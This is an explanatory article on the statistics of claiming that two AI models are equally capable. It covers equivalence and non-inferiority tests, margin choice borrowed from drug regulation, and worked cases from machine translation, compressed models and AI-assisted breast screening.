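# Statistical standards for declaring two AI models equivalent in capability

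## What a parity claim asserts, and why "no significant difference" does not prove it

A parity claim is a statement that two AI models are equally capable, or close enough for some purpose. Developers make such claims when they release a cheaper version of an existing model, and buyers rely on them when they swap one supplier's model for another's. The evidence is usually each model's average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A statistical test that finds no significant difference between the scores does not prove that the models are equally capable, though people often call them "tied" or "on par" on that basis.

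A parity claim concerns the gap, the true difference between two models on a stated measure over a stated population of tasks. The gap is Δ = μ_A − μ_B, where μ_A is the average score model A would earn if run on every task in the population, and μ_B is the same for model B. Two models may differ by one point in accuracy on school mathematics and by fifteen on tax law, so "on par" has no definite meaning without a named measure and population. Because two distinct models will almost never have a gap of exactly zero, a usable claim also needs a margin, the largest gap the claimant will still call "the same", chosen before seeing the data. Parity within two points, for example, means that Δ lies between −2 and +2.

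### What two scores reveal about the gap

Nobody can run a model on the whole population of tasks, so evaluators draw a sample. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 385 of another 500 from the same population (77%). The observed gap is 3 points. A different draw of questions would have produced a somewhat different figure, because some draws happen to contain more questions that a given model can answer. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. (Evaluators more often give both models the same questions, which changes the arithmetic. Separate draws are the simplest case.)

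The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. For an average, it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual measurements and n is their number (Krishnamachari, 2026, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students). For answers that are either right or wrong, s is √(p(1−p)), where p is the share correct. Model A's standard error is then √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or 1.8 points, and model B's is 1.9. Squared standard errors of independent samples add, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points.

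A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the gap is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. In the example it is 0.25, so two equal models would differ by 3 points or more about one time in four. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05. If two models are equal, this rule limits the chance that an evaluator will report a difference between them, a false positive, to 5%. Because 0.25 is above 0.05, the evaluator reports "no significant difference".

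The non-significant result in the example does not establish parity, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.1 to +8.1 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a gap, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed value. The data are therefore compatible with B being two points better, with the models being equal, and with A being eight points better. The p-value of 0.25 is not the probability that the models are equal, because it is calculated by assuming that they are.

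### Why a small test never finds a difference

Power is the probability that a test gives a positive result when that result is true. For a significance test, the positive result is "there is a difference". In the table, the two scores stay at 80% and 77%, and only the number of questions changes.

| Questions per model | 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points | p-value | Power if the true gap is 3 points |
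|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8.4 to +14.4 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 500 | −2.1 to +8.1 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 5,000 | +1.4 to +4.6 | 0.0003 | 95% |

With 100 questions per model, an evaluator would miss a real 3-point gap 92% of the time. Detecting that gap with the customary 80% power takes about 2,940 questions per model. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of parity, parity would be easier to prove with fewer questions. Textbooks call the mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference "accepting the null hypothesis." Rerunning the same 100 questions fifty times does not help much, because the reruns reduce the noise in each answer but add no new questions. Krishnamachari calls counting such repeats as fresh data "pseudoreplication."

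Large tests have the opposite problem. With 100,000 questions per model, a gap of half a percentage point at around 80% accuracy is statistically significant, even though many users would consider it too small to matter.

A non-significant result from a powerful test is some evidence for parity. If the 5,000-question comparison had shown no significant difference, a true gap of 3 points would have been hard to believe, because the test would detect such a gap 95% of the time. An evaluator who reasons this way has already chosen a gap that matters, and can test against it directly with an equivalence test. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true gap is at least as large as this margin, so rejecting the null supports parity. The standard version is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests".

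A standard significance test and an equivalence test can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons, each between a language model and a compressed copy on one benchmark task. A compressed copy stores the model's numbers in fewer bits so that it costs less to run. In 1,317 of the comparisons, a standard test showed no significant difference. Only 110 of those also passed an equivalence test with a margin of two points, and the other 1,207, about 92%, were inconclusive. The data come from one community leaderboard and one vendor, and many of the evaluations used few questions, so the percentage could be quite different elsewhere.

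A comparison can be inconclusive about parity even when it detects a difference. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports three inconclusive comparisons between ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers. Each used 198 questions from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and a margin fixed in advance. In one, the confidence interval excluded zero, so there was evidence of a difference but not enough to tell whether it was small enough to ignore.

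### Three claims that share one word

Even a well-run test supports only the claim it addresses, and "parity" covers at least three.

The weakest parity claim is that two models have the same average score. If model A scores 90% on mathematics and 70% on law, while model B scores 70% on mathematics and 90% on law, they tie at 80% on an even mixture of the two, but a law firm would be wrong to treat them as interchangeable.

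Claiming that two models perform equally on every kind of task is stronger than claiming that they perform equally on average, and it requires a separate comparison for each kind. Each comparison uses fewer questions than the overall one, so it is more likely to be non-significant because it has too little data. A report that two models "do not differ significantly in any category" may therefore sound stronger than a report of equal averages while resting on weaker evidence.

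The most demanding parity claim is that two models give the same output on each input, or the same distribution of outputs where outputs are partly random. This matters to someone who has tested a product with one model and wants to switch to another without retesting. Average scores are a poor guide to whether the claim holds. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed copy scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions from one subject of the exam benchmark MMLU, compression changed 34 answers from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so the score stayed the same although about a third of the answers had switched. Singh warns that exact cancellation is more likely with so few questions, and that this case came from the older, noisier part of the data.

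Two models that produce identical outputs perform equally on every kind of task, and so have equal average performance. However, models with equal averages can differ on particular kinds of task, and models that perform equally on every kind of task can still produce different outputs. The evidence offered for parity is nearly always about the average.

### Human parity in translation

The same problems arise when a model is compared with people. In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018), first gives an intuitive definition, under which a machine has reached human parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent to a human one. For measurement, the paper replaces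 this with a statistical definition, under which parity holds when there is no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of the machine and human translations. The statistical definition is an example of the fallacy of accepting the null hypothesis, because it treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none. A mediocre system could meet it if the team collected few enough scores.

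The Microsoft study, though, collected at least 1,827 ratings per system. Bilingual crowd workers rated, from 0 to 100, how accurately each candidate translation conveyed the meaning of the source sentence. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and human translations commissioned from a vendor averaged 68.5. The same analysis did find a significant difference between these and Google translations that people had corrected by hand, which averaged 67.3, so the evaluation could detect a difference of little more than a point. The original reference translation from the public test set, also by humans, scored 62.1. The two human translations of the same news differed by six points, so whether a system reaches "human parity" depends heavily on which human translation it is compared with.

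The weakness lay mostly in what the raters saw. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the Microsoft team's published human and machine translations together, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. On accuracy of meaning for single sentences, raters favoured the human version in 86 of the 189 judgements that expressed a preference (p = 0.244), again not a significant difference. For whole articles, they favoured it in 104 of 178 (p < 0.05). On the quality of the English alone, they preferred the human version for sentences (106 of 172) and more strongly for articles (99 of 143). In one article about a new app, the human translator used the same name for the app throughout, while the machine used three different names, which a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice.

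Läubli and colleagues had only four raters for each question, and the raters agreed rather weakly, so the evidence on accuracy for whole articles is not overwhelming. The pattern across all conditions is more persuasive than any one p-value. They noted in a footnote that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the Microsoft definition does not require.

Machine translation has improved a great deal since. WMT, the field's annual conference, has professional annotators mark errors in both human and machine translations. In the campaigns examined in *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. In 2025, on test documents that the organisers had deliberately made harder, human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs (Kocmi,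 Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The human translations in these contests vary in quality. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of their segments contained at least one marked error.

Showing raters whole documents solves less of the problem than the 2018 dispute suggested. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) built scrambled documents by combining segments from different English-to-Korean translation systems. Professional translators, scoring segment by segment with the full document in view, gave coherent documents 86.1 points on average and scrambled ones 86.9. The difference passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. Yet when raters saw a coherent and a scrambled passage together and had to say which was the work of a single translator, they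 chose the coherent one in 87.3% of trials. The average scores were equivalent, but they did not capture a difference that raters could usually see in a direct comparison.

Results on typical text are also weak evidence of performance on other kinds of text. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that people wrote or chose because most leading systems failed on them. In one, an English sentence mentions two nurses who share a men's sprint record, and systems translating it into Czech made the nurses women. On a 911-example subset, the best of 29 models passed about 42%, while the human translations passed nearly all. This gap overstates the human advantage, because an example could enter the collection only if its human translation passed and most of the machine translations failed. In a separate, fairer check on 317 examples, annotators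 who did not see the pass criteria rated the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and the best model they assessed 77.0.

### What published equivalence claims report

Outsiders could dispute the Microsoft team's translation claim because the team stated its definition and released its data. Most claims about compressed models give outsiders much less to work with. Singh also audited published statements that a compressed model performs as well as its original, or negligibly worse. He preregistered the audit, fixing the rules before computing any verdicts. He took every qualifying claim from three sampling frames: method papers, official model cards (descriptions released with a model) and documentation from vendors of software that runs models. This gave 17 claims, but he later excluded one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in its source, which left 16.

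None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used words alone, such as "negligible". Six gave a number, but each was a result measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model recovered. None released question-level outputs for the tasks its claim rested on, though three released them for other tasks. Without these outputs, outsiders cannot check whether the two models agree on each question. Singh's calculation could not be applied to five of the 16. Some omitted the number of questions or the original model's score, some showed their main evidence only as a chart image, and one used a graded score, whereas his method requires answers marked right or wrong.

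Singh asked whether each reported evaluation was large enough to support its claim, and he calls no claim false. He had to supply the margin himself, and at two points, 10 of the remaining 11 evaluations were large enough. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, used 1,838 questions where his formula required 2,010, but it would have been large enough if the two models disagreed slightly less often than he assumed. No source reported its rate of disagreement, so he estimated it from his collection of public comparisons. His count of undersized evaluations also went from one to five to four and back to one as he revised his reading of his own rules, and he discloses each change. Sixteen claims from three frames cannot show how common missing margins and outputs are across the field. His findings about these omissions are easier to trust than his sample-size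 verdicts because anyone can confirm them by reading the 16 sources.

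## The tests that can support parity: equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity. If Δ is the gap, as before, and m is the margin, its two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m
- Alternative hypothesis: −m < Δ < m

An evaluator who cannot reject this null hypothesis has not established parity, but has not shown that the models differ either. A larger evaluation might still establish parity.

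Drug regulators needed equivalence tests before AI evaluators did. A generic drug maker has to show that its tablet delivers about as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original does. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, made the case for the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). TOST splits the null hypothesis into two halves and tests each separately.

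### TOST step by step

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and A scores 81% and B 80%. Only A is right on 60 questions, and only B is right on 50. The observed gap d is 1 point, and its standard error (SE) is 1.05 points. If each model had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the SE would have been about 1.8 points, because one set could be easier than the other by chance.

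With a margin of 2 points, TOST has three steps.

1. The lower test checks whether A could be worse than B by 2 points or more. Its statistic is (d + m)/SE = (1 + 2)/1.05 = 2.86, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The evaluator rejects that possibility.
2. The upper test checks whether A could be better than B by 2 points or more. Its statistic is (m − d)/SE = (2 − 1)/1.05 = 0.95, which gives a p-value of 0.17. The evaluator cannot reject that possibility.
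3. The evaluator claims parity only if both p-values are below 0.05. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two, here 0.17, so the parity claim fails.

With a margin of 3 points, the two test statistics become 3.81 and 1.90, the larger p-value is 0.028, and the equivalence claim passes. The claim would pass on any dataset if the margin were wide enough (here, above about 2.7 points), so the evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results.

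TOST runs each of its two tests at the full 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests, because both must succeed before the evaluator can claim parity. A correction is needed when success on either test would be enough to announce a discovery, since the chance of a false discovery can then reach 10%. Suppose the true gap is exactly 2 points. The evaluator can then claim parity wrongly only if the upper test rejects by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to reject as well cannot raise that rate. The same reasoning applies to the lower test if the true gap is −2. Because the gap cannot equal both values, the two error rates do not add.

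Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Roger Berger, in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), distinguishes it from the union-intersection test, in which each component test must use a stricter significance level than the overall test.

Hauck and Anderson proposed a procedure that relaxes the requirement that both tests succeed. Its p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values instead of the larger one. Schuirmann objected with an example in which the one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40. Neither test comes close to ruling out a large gap, yet the procedure gives a p-value of 0.04, which would count as equivalence. He granted that it has somewhat more power in moderately small studies, but argued that an inadequate study should have no chance of proving equivalence.

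### The interval rule

The upper test rejects when (m − d)/SE is above 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. This is equivalent to d + 1.645 × SE < m. The lower test rejects when d − 1.645 × SE > −m. Both tests reject exactly when the ordinary 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −m and m. In the example, the interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points, so it fits within a margin of 3 but not 2.

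TOST at the 5% level uses a 90% confidence interval because it leaves 5% in each tail. Some guides are stricter. Krishnamachari tells engineering students to check that the 95% interval lies inside the margin, which amounts to running each one-sided test at 2.5%. The choice of interval can change the result in a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of output from a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the paper declared the two equivalent. By the usual formula, the 95% interval would run from about −0.020 to 0.251, just past the margin. The declaration is correct under TOST at the 5% level but fails Krishnamachari's rule.

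### Four possible verdicts

An evaluator can run a difference test and an equivalence test on the same data, since they test different hypotheses. The table shows one example of each of the four possible combinations of results, with a 2-point margin and two models that score differently on 11% of the questions.

| Verdict | Questions | Observed gap | 90% interval | p, difference test | p, TOST |
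|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 5,000 | 4.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 | < 0.001 | > 0.99 |
| Equivalent | 5,000 | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Both | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Inconclusive | 1,000 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The "both" and "inconclusive" rows have the same scores, 81% and 80%. With 1,000 questions, the evaluator can't conclude that A is better than B or that its advantage is smaller than 2 points. With 5,000, the evaluator can conclude both, and the two conclusions are compatible because a gap can be real and small.

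*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, uses an equivalence test to check whether models do equally well in English and Korean. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed with a margin of 10 points. For four of them, including Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a difference test also found a significant gap, of at most 4.8 points. *NOLLI* calls these cases "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent", which is a fair description only for a user who would ignore a 10-point gap.

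Before TOST, drug statisticians often used what Schuirmann calls the power approach, which cannot find that two drugs are both significantly different and equivalent. They ran an ordinary difference test and declared equivalence if the result was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a gap the size of the margin. This is more careful than relying on "no significant difference" alone, but it can still give the wrong answer. Schuirmann gives the example of a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the power approach declares equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the estimate is far more precise, but the approach does not declare equivalence because the difference is now significant. TOST sensibly does the opposite, declaring equivalence only in the second case.

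The power approach is also too lenient in some studies. In a trial of about 42 people, it could declare equivalence up to 9.6% of the time when the drugs differed by the full margin, and this maximum rises towards 20% as trials grow. With TOST, the rate never exceeds the chosen 5%.

Most of Singh's comparisons of compressed models with their originals were inconclusive at a 2-point margin. Of the 390 that showed a significant difference, 11 also passed the equivalence test, so their verdict is "both". The share of inconclusive cases was 78% among the newer compression methods and 69% among the older ones. The newer methods changed fewer answers, but many of the evaluations were still too small to establish parity within 2 points.

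A finding that two models are "different" can mean that the gap exceeds the margin, or that the gap is not zero but may or may not exceed the margin. For example, if A leads by 1.8 points on 5,000 questions, the 90% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.6, so the gap is not zero but could be on either side of the margin. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend three-sided testing, which separates these cases by adding to TOST a check on whether the gap lies beyond the margin in either direction. They report that the extra check does not worsen error rates or power.

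### Equivalent, not worse than, no more capable than

Many people who say "on par" need only one of the two one-sided tests in TOST. A company switching to a cheaper model wants to know that it is not much worse, and would be glad if it were better, so it needs a non-inferiority test. A safety argument may need the other test. If a developer argues that a new model adds no risk because its dangerous capabilities are no greater than those of a model already on the market, it must rule out that the new model is more capable in those areas by more than the margin.

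With Δ still standing for A's score minus B's, the 1,000-question example gives a different answer for each claim.

| Claim, at a 2-point margin | What the evaluator must show | Condition on the 90% interval (−0.7 to 2.7) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equivalent | −2 < Δ < 2 | Both ends inside the margin | Not shown (p = 0.17) |
| A is not worse than B | Δ > −2 | Lower end above −2 | Shown (p = 0.002) |
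| A is no more capable than B | Δ < 2 | Upper end below 2 | Not shown (p = 0.17) |

A developer who ran the familiar non-inferiority test in a safety case would pass here, but the result would be worthless because a model far more dangerous than B would also pass. An equivalence test would wrongly fail a model much weaker than B, which is no problem for safety. The "no more capable" claim also has a weakness, since anything that lowers A's score, such as badly written prompts, makes it easier to support.

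*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a non-inferiority test to decide when researchers may replace a human data annotator with a language model. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures whether agreement among the three falls. The model passes if the evaluator can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

Omar and colleagues checked the test's decisions by simulating annotators whose error rates they controlled. With 200 items, models that made fewer errors than the humans passed 98.4% of the time, and models that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. They then kept everything else fixed and replaced the non-inferiority rule with an equivalence rule, under which a model also fails if it raises agreement by too much. The pass rate of the better models fell from 98.4% to 3.0%.

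The equivalence rule worked correctly, since the better models did differ from the humans. But someone using it to decide whether to replace an annotator would have rejected nearly every model that was an improvement. Omar and colleagues recommend equivalence when researchers study human disagreement itself, because labels that are more consistent than people's would misrepresent those people. They also warn that a model may fail the equivalence test because it is better than the humans.

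Proving equivalence takes a lot of data, even when the models really are equivalent. With the margin widened to 12.5%, simulated models exactly as accurate as the humans passed the equivalence rule 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. These figures concern agreement between annotators, so they do not apply directly to two models' benchmark scores, but proving equivalence on benchmarks also takes a lot of data.

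### How many questions an equivalence test needs

The required number of questions follows from the interval rule. If σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question, then SE = σ/√n for n questions. Here z(q) is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution, so z(0.95) = 1.645. Each one-sided test has level α, and β is the probability of failing to detect true parity, so the power is 1 − β.

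Suppose the true gap is zero. The observed gap then varies around zero with standard deviation SE, and TOST passes when it is closer to zero than m − z(1−α) × SE. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of that is

2Φ(m/SE − z(1−α)) − 1.

Setting this equal to 1 − β gives m/SE = z(1−α) + z(1−β/2). Substituting σ/√n for SE and solving for n gives

n = (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2))² × σ² / m².

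The formula uses β/2 because the test can fail if the observed gap is too large in either direction. At the usual 5% level and 80% power, the squared term is (1.645 + 1.282)², or 8.56. For right-or-wrong answers and a true gap of zero, σ² equals the share of questions that only one model answers correctly, which is 0.11 in the example. A margin of 2 points (0.02) therefore needs about 2,360 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples this to about 9,420.

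The 1,000-question comparison was too small, with only a 21% chance of establishing parity within 2 points even if A and B had been exactly equal. Schuirmann found a similar problem in drug trials, where identical drugs pass TOST just under 25% of the time when the margin is only twice the standard error.

Singh's planning tables use z(1−β) where the formula above has z(1−β/2). That is correct for a non-inferiority test, but for TOST at a true gap of zero it gives about 60% power, not the 80% he states. His TOST requirements should be about 39% higher. For the exam benchmark MMLU, with a typical rate of disagreement and a 2-point margin, he lists 2,164 questions, but 80% power takes about 3,000. Some of the 10 of 11 published evaluations he found large enough may therefore be too small. He also writes that detecting a difference the size of the margin takes more questions than certifying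 parity, but with the corrected formula it takes about 8% fewer.

All these figures assume that the models are exactly equal. If the true gap is δ, the evaluator has to separate it from the nearer edge of the margin, and the distance left is m − |δ|. Once δ is well away from zero, only the test on that side can realistically fail, and the requirement is approximately

n = (z(1−α) + z(1−β))² × σ² / (m − |δ|)².

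| True gap, in points | Questions needed for parity within 2 points (80% power) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,360 |
| 0.5 | 3,070 |
| 1.0 | 6,800 |
| 1.5 | 27,000 |
| 1.9 | 680,000 |

If the true gap between the models equals the margin, no number of questions is enough to show parity, because the claim of parity is false. An evaluator who expects a gap of about a point should plan for 6,800 questions instead of 2,360, or decide in advance whether a wider margin would be acceptable.

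Equivalence tests need much less data when scores vary little from question to question. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies TOST to all 28 pairs of eight top-scoring models, with only 62 questions per model and a 5-point margin. This test can pass only if the standard deviation of the scores is below about 17 points. Graded scores bunched near the top of the scale may well meet that condition. Right-or-wrong answers at 80% accuracy have a standard deviation of 40 points, so the same test could never pass on them, even if the two models tied exactly.

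### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods give the probability that two particular models are equivalent, whereas TOST only limits how often evaluators wrongly claim parity. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing which gaps are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. The psychologist John Kruschke popularised the region of practical equivalence, a range of gaps too small to matter, which plays the same role as −m to m. Under his rule, the analyst accepts equivalence if the 95% most credible values of the gap all lie inside the region, rejects it if they all lie outside, and otherwise withholds judgement.

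Alessio Benavoli and colleagues brought the region of practical equivalence into machine learning in 2017 to compare classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). Their method gives the probabilities that one classifier is better by more than the margin, that the two are practically equivalent, and that the other is better by more than the margin. In the 1,000-question example, a flat prior, which favours no particular gap, gives a 17% chance that A is better by more than 2 points, an 83% chance that the gap is within 2 points, and a 0.2% chance that B is better by more than 2 points. Readers may find these probabilities more useful than "TOST p = 0.17".

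With a flat prior, the Bayesian and TOST verdicts rarely differ, because the posterior is centred on the observed gap, with the standard error as its standard deviation. When they do differ, it is because some rules are stricter. TOST allows up to 5% of the posterior beyond each edge of the margin. A rule requiring a 95% probability of equivalence allows 5% beyond both edges combined, and Kruschke's rule allows 2.5% beyond each. Suppose two models have the same score on 900 questions, but on 11% of the questions only one of them is right. TOST passes with a 2-point margin (p = 0.035), but the probability of equivalence is 93%, short of the required 95%. In the 1,000-question example with a 3-point margin, TOST passes and the probability of equivalence is 97%, but Kruschke's rule is inconclusive because the 95% range ends at 3.05 points.

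An informative prior can cause a much larger disagreement. Suppose an analyst has seen many compressed models and expects the gap for a new one to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. After the same 1,000 questions, the probability that the gap is within 2 points is 98%, so the analyst accepts parity where TOST does not establish it. Most of that confidence came from the prior, which alone gave parity a 95% probability. If the true gap were 2 points, this analyst would still accept parity about 39% of the time, compared with at most 5% for TOST. This approach may be reasonable for a buyer whose prior rests on a good record of similar models, but it is a poor basis for a vendor's public claim, since the vendor chooses the prior and readers may not share it.

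The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that both kinds of test leave out the consequences of being wrong. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (1998), he argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision that should depend on those consequences, and that analysing it this way gives seriously different results from the usual significance tests. In a simple version for AI models, a buyer with a flat prior and an 83% probability of parity within 2 points should switch to the cheaper model if a bad switch would cost less than about five times as much as passing up a good one. A start-up that can switch back within a day might accept those odds, but a hospital that would have to revalidate its software probably should not.

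## Choosing the margin

In the 1,000-question example, the same data show models A and B to be equivalent at a margin of 3 points but not at 2. Without a stated margin, "statistically equivalent" could mean that two models are within half a point of each other or within ten. How close is close enough depends on what people use the models for and how much a wrong answer would hurt them. A test cannot determine this, so someone has to choose the margin and justify it.

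### How drug regulators set margins

Drug companies have had to justify the margins in their trials for decades. When a deadly disease has a proven treatment, giving trial patients a placebo would be unethical, so a company compares its new drug with the proven one, called the control, and tries to show that the new drug is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two margins for such trials in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). M1 is the control's whole benefit over a placebo, so a new drug that falls short of the control by less than M1 must still be better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, and it can never exceed M1.

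The FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 2.1. The FDA set M1 at 2.1 points because the true benefit might be that low. It then judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points. The FDA approved reteplase after a trial ruled out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase.

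M1 comes from data and the assumption that the control works as well in the new trial as in the old ones. M2 is a judgement, and drug companies objected to it. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that meeting M1 should be enough, avoiding a "subjective" decision about how much benefit to preserve. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, companies also called M2 "vaguely" defined, and the FDA did not redefine it in the final version.

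Companies could run smaller trials by using M1 as the margin. For reteplase, M1 would have doubled the margin and cut the number of patients needed to about a quarter, but it would also have allowed up to 21 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with about 10 under M2. The FDA argues for M2 on the grounds that these trials have no placebo group because patients should not go without the control's benefit. It says approving a drug that loses most of that benefit would defeat the purpose.

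Preserving a fixed share of the benefit has a weakness too. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency points out that half of a very large benefit can still be a loss that patients would not accept. It wants companies to base the margin on what the loss would mean for patients, not on what their trial is big enough to meet. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, it says, they should admit that they cannot show non-inferiority. An AI evaluator with only 200 questions faces the same temptation to choose a margin the test can meet, such as 10 points.

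The FDA says a successful non-inferiority trial rarely supports calling a drug "equivalent" or "similar" to the control, and that a margin for equivalence should usually be smaller than M2.

The FDA uses one standard equivalence range for generic drugs. Under its 2001 guidance, the maker measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and divides the generic's average by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for this ratio must usually lie between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower (1/0.80 = 1.25), so the verdict is the same whichever drug's average is the divisor. A generic with an observed ratio of 90% and an interval from 79% to 102% would fail. The FDA replaced this guidance in May 2026 with *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*.

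The 80–125% range is also a judgement. DrugFuture's *General Guidances*, a copy of a US Pharmacopeia chapter, attributes it to the FDA's Division of Bioequivalence. Its advantage is that generic drug makers cannot choose a margin to suit their own data. AI evaluators have no such convention, so they choose a margin for each study.

### A margin in practice: AI in breast screening

A Swedish trial shows how a preset margin changes the reading of a non-significant result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. The main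 outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control group's.

The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, included 1, so the difference was not significant (p = 0.41). The upper end was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

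That conclusion did not depend on the p-value. A trial a quarter of the size that found the same ratio would have had a p-value of about 0.67, which looks even more like "no difference". But its interval would have run from about 0.48 to 1.60, so the researchers could not have ruled out a 50% rise in interval cancers. The actual trial does not show that the two kinds of screening are equivalent either, because its interval extends down to 0.65, so AI-supported screening may be considerably better.

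Interval cancers are rare, so the 20% margin allowed only about 35 extra per 100,000 women (20% of 1.76 per 1,000). The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives the result in absolute terms, with a confidence interval that extends to 28 extra cancers per 100,000. A wide margin here benefits health services short of radiologists, because AI-supported screening reduces reading work, but women whose cancers are missed would be harmed. The trial's other results make this trade-off easier to accept. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

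*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that also had a non-significant result. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it (p = 0.052). The researchers reported that detection had not declined, which was a fair conclusion only because the confidence interval for the ratio of detection rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, leaving almost no room for a decline.

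### Possible grounds for an AI margin

Evaluators of AI models could justify a margin in several ways. The closest equivalent of the FDA's method uses the gap between successive releases. Suppose a developer's newest model scores 80% and its predecessor 76%, with a 95% confidence interval for the improvement from 2.5 to 5.5 points. A margin of 5 points would be too wide, because even the predecessor could be declared equivalent to the newest model. Following the FDA, the evaluator would treat the lower end of the interval, 2.5 points, as M1 and might set the margin at half of that, 1.25 points. If the two models being compared disagree on 11% of the questions, as A and B do, showing equivalence at that margin takes about 6,000 questions.

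AI evaluators have an advantage over drug companies because they can run the predecessor again, on the same questions and under the same conditions as the other two models. The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with a placebo group and both drugs scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, whereas running an old model on a benchmark harms nobody. But the size of a release gap depends partly on how often a developer releases models. Frequent small updates would produce very narrow margins, and one large jump would produce a wide one. As with drugs, half of a large improvement may be too much to lose.

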